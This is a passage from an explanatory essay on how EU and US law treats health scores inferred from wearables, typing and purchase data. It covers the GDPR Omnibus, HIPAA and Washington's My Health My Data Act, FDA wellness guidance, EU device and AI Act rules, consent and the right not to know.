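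The member states would also simplify how organisations deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests from the public. This could do harm, because an access request is often the only way to discover an inference. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. She also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. The campaign group EDRi welcomed the member states' first compromise in March but still wanted lawmakers to reject the package (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

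None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on its own position before negotiations can begin, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Agreement may be difficult. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments. Until any changes become law, the existing GDPR and the Court's broad reading of it apply.

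### Washington State and the limits of HIPAA

Whether HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, protects health data depends mostly on who holds the data. The law covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that process data for them. It generally doesn't cover a company that sells watches directly to the public. HIPAA can therefore protect a heart recording in a hospital's files but not the same recording on the watchmaker's servers, regardless of how many sensors the watch has.

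Washington State tried to fill this gap in 2023 by passing the My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024. The Act covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can see and delete their data, but the Act gives them no right to correct it.

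Under the state attorney general's guidance, a shop's record that someone bought toilet paper isn't health data just because it has something to do with digestion, but the Act applies if the shop uses a customer's purchases to calculate a pregnancy score. This test is narrower than the European one because it depends on what the company has actually inferred. It is also easier to apply, since nobody has to guess what could be inferred from a shopping list. The drawback is that a company can collect years of typing and movement data before the Act's rules on inferences apply to it.

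Consumers can sue under the Act themselves. The first such lawsuit, filed against Amazon in February 2025, alleged that the company had collected location data through software embedded in other companies' phone apps. Location data alone can reveal a lot about a person's health, for example if their phone is at a cancer clinic every Tuesday.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its power to act against deceptive business practices. In 2023 the discount pharmacy service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers such as Facebook despite promising not to. The data resembled the orders in the European pharmacy case, but much of the American case rested on the broken promise, so a company that promises less is harder to catch this way. The Washington Act does not protect people in their role as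 employees, so an employer there that scores its staff's fatigue may fall outside it.

### When a score becomes a medical device

Privacy law controls who may use a score. Device law is meant to ensure that the score works, but it applies only to products with a medical purpose. The FDA has long declined to regulate low-risk "general wellness" products if they promote a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat a disease.

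In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose wristband estimates the wearer's blood pressure from data recorded during sleep. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device even with a disclaimer. Whoop disagreed publicly and kept selling it.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance and moved towards Whoop's position. A noninvasive wearable that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if the company offers the estimate only for wellness and doesn't present it as a diagnosis or a substitute for a medical device. The company also shouldn't display figures that look like clinical readings unless it has validated them. The agency had first emphasised what the estimate measured, but the revision gives more weight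 to the company's stated purpose for it.

For blood pressure this may do limited harm, because anyone can check the estimate with a cuff from a pharmacy. People have no similar way to check an inferred score. A company could take the hypothetical score of 0.37 for cognitive decline, rename it "brain readiness" and recommend more sleep. It would probably have a better chance of avoiding review than a company that honestly called the same number a dementia risk. Regulators can look beyond the label to how a product works and how the company advertises it, but the rule still gives companies a reason to be vague, and the scores with the least clear meaning may not have to be tested.

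Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, covers a product also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states. Its definition of a medical device includes software for predicting disease, so software that forecasts dementia in healthy people qualifies, while a lifestyle app doesn't. An outside body generally has to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Some products approved under the older rules have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their risk.

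The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU fast-tracked a delay (ztfr.eu, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, 2026). The member states wanted the duties to apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (CADE, *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*). They confirmed a compromise with Parliament's negotiators on 13 May 2026 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026), and the full Parliament approved the simplified rules in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

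One part of this package could make scores fairer. Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a proposal to let AI companies use sensitive data, exceptionally and with safeguards, to detect and correct bias. Researchers needed to know patients' skin colour to find that pulse oximeters missed low oxygen more often in people with dark skin. Developers can't run the same check without collecting such data.

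The table compares the rules by what mainly triggers them.

| Rule | Main trigger | Effect of adding signals |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Source: who holds the data | None |
| GDPR protection for health data | Content: what someone could deduce | Joining ordinary datasets can bring them under the rule |
| Washington's Act | Content: what the company has inferred | None directly |
| FDA wellness guidance | Claim, and partly content | None directly |
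| EU device rules | Claim: the manufacturer's stated purpose | None directly |
| AI Act duties for medical devices | The device's risk class | None directly |
| Right to reasonable inferences (proposed) | Content, and how someone uses it | None directly |

### Consent to an inference nobody has thought of

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation should help protect people when a company thinks of a new inference to draw from their data. Parziale and Mascalzoni (2022) explain in *Digital Biomarkers in Psychiatric Research* that organisations must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use it in an incompatible way. A keyboard company that collected typing data to improve its spelling corrections would have to ask its users' permission before using that data to estimate their dementia risk.

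Wachter and Mittelstadt think the principle has worked poorly because companies often describe their purposes so broadly that almost anything fits. "Improving our services and your wellbeing" could cover both correcting your spelling and estimating your risk of dementia. A better consent request would name the inference, such as "we will use your typing to estimate your risk of dementia", and the company would have to ask again for each new condition. That is manageable for one disease, but a model's breadth causes difficulty here, as it does with false alarms. A sleep model that covers 188 conditions would need either 188 questions or a single question too vague to mean much.

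Research is a partial exception. Parziale and Mascalzoni note that researchers may reuse personal data for studies not mentioned when the data were collected, and that countries can limit people's rights to see, correct or erase data if exercising them would seriously impair the research. Researchers must have safeguards in place. This is reasonable, because medical knowledge would advance much more slowly if every new question required fresh consent from everyone. But studying typing is hard to distinguish from developing a typing product. The member states' version of the Omnibus would add a principle-based definition of scientific research and further exemptions, so a lot will depend on whether a company's product development can qualify as research.

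Using several data sources also makes it harder to know who is responsible, though this depends more on the number of organisations involved than on the number of sensors. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Parziale and Mascalzoni conclude that in a drug trial this is likely to be the company sponsoring the study. Hospitals, app makers and data banks may also be involved, and their roles depend on what they actually do, whatever the contract calls them. A user whose score draws on a phone, a watch and a keyboard app from three companies may have to withdraw consent three times, while a single request might be enough if one company makes all three.

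### The right not to know

Most of these rights help people find out more, but some people would prefer not to learn that they may develop dementia. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, the Oviedo Convention, gives everyone the right to know the information collected about their health, but also requires doctors and others to respect the wishes of people who don't want to be told. The convention binds only the countries that have ratified it, which do not include Germany or the United Kingdom.

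An app that sends such a person an alert at breakfast has already gone against their wishes. Explicit consent could prevent this if the app asked before calculating the score and again before showing it. Asking before the calculation matters because the right only protects people from being told the result. A company could still calculate the score and keep it without telling the user.

A patient's choice about which results to learn is harder to honour when one tool covers many diseases. Suppose a patient wants to know about their kidneys but not about dementia. The sleep model's risk scores tend to rise and fall together, so if the patient learned that their kidney score was high, they could reasonably suspect that their dementia score was high too. The clinic could report only the part of the risk specific to the kidneys, but that might omit most of what the patient had asked to know.
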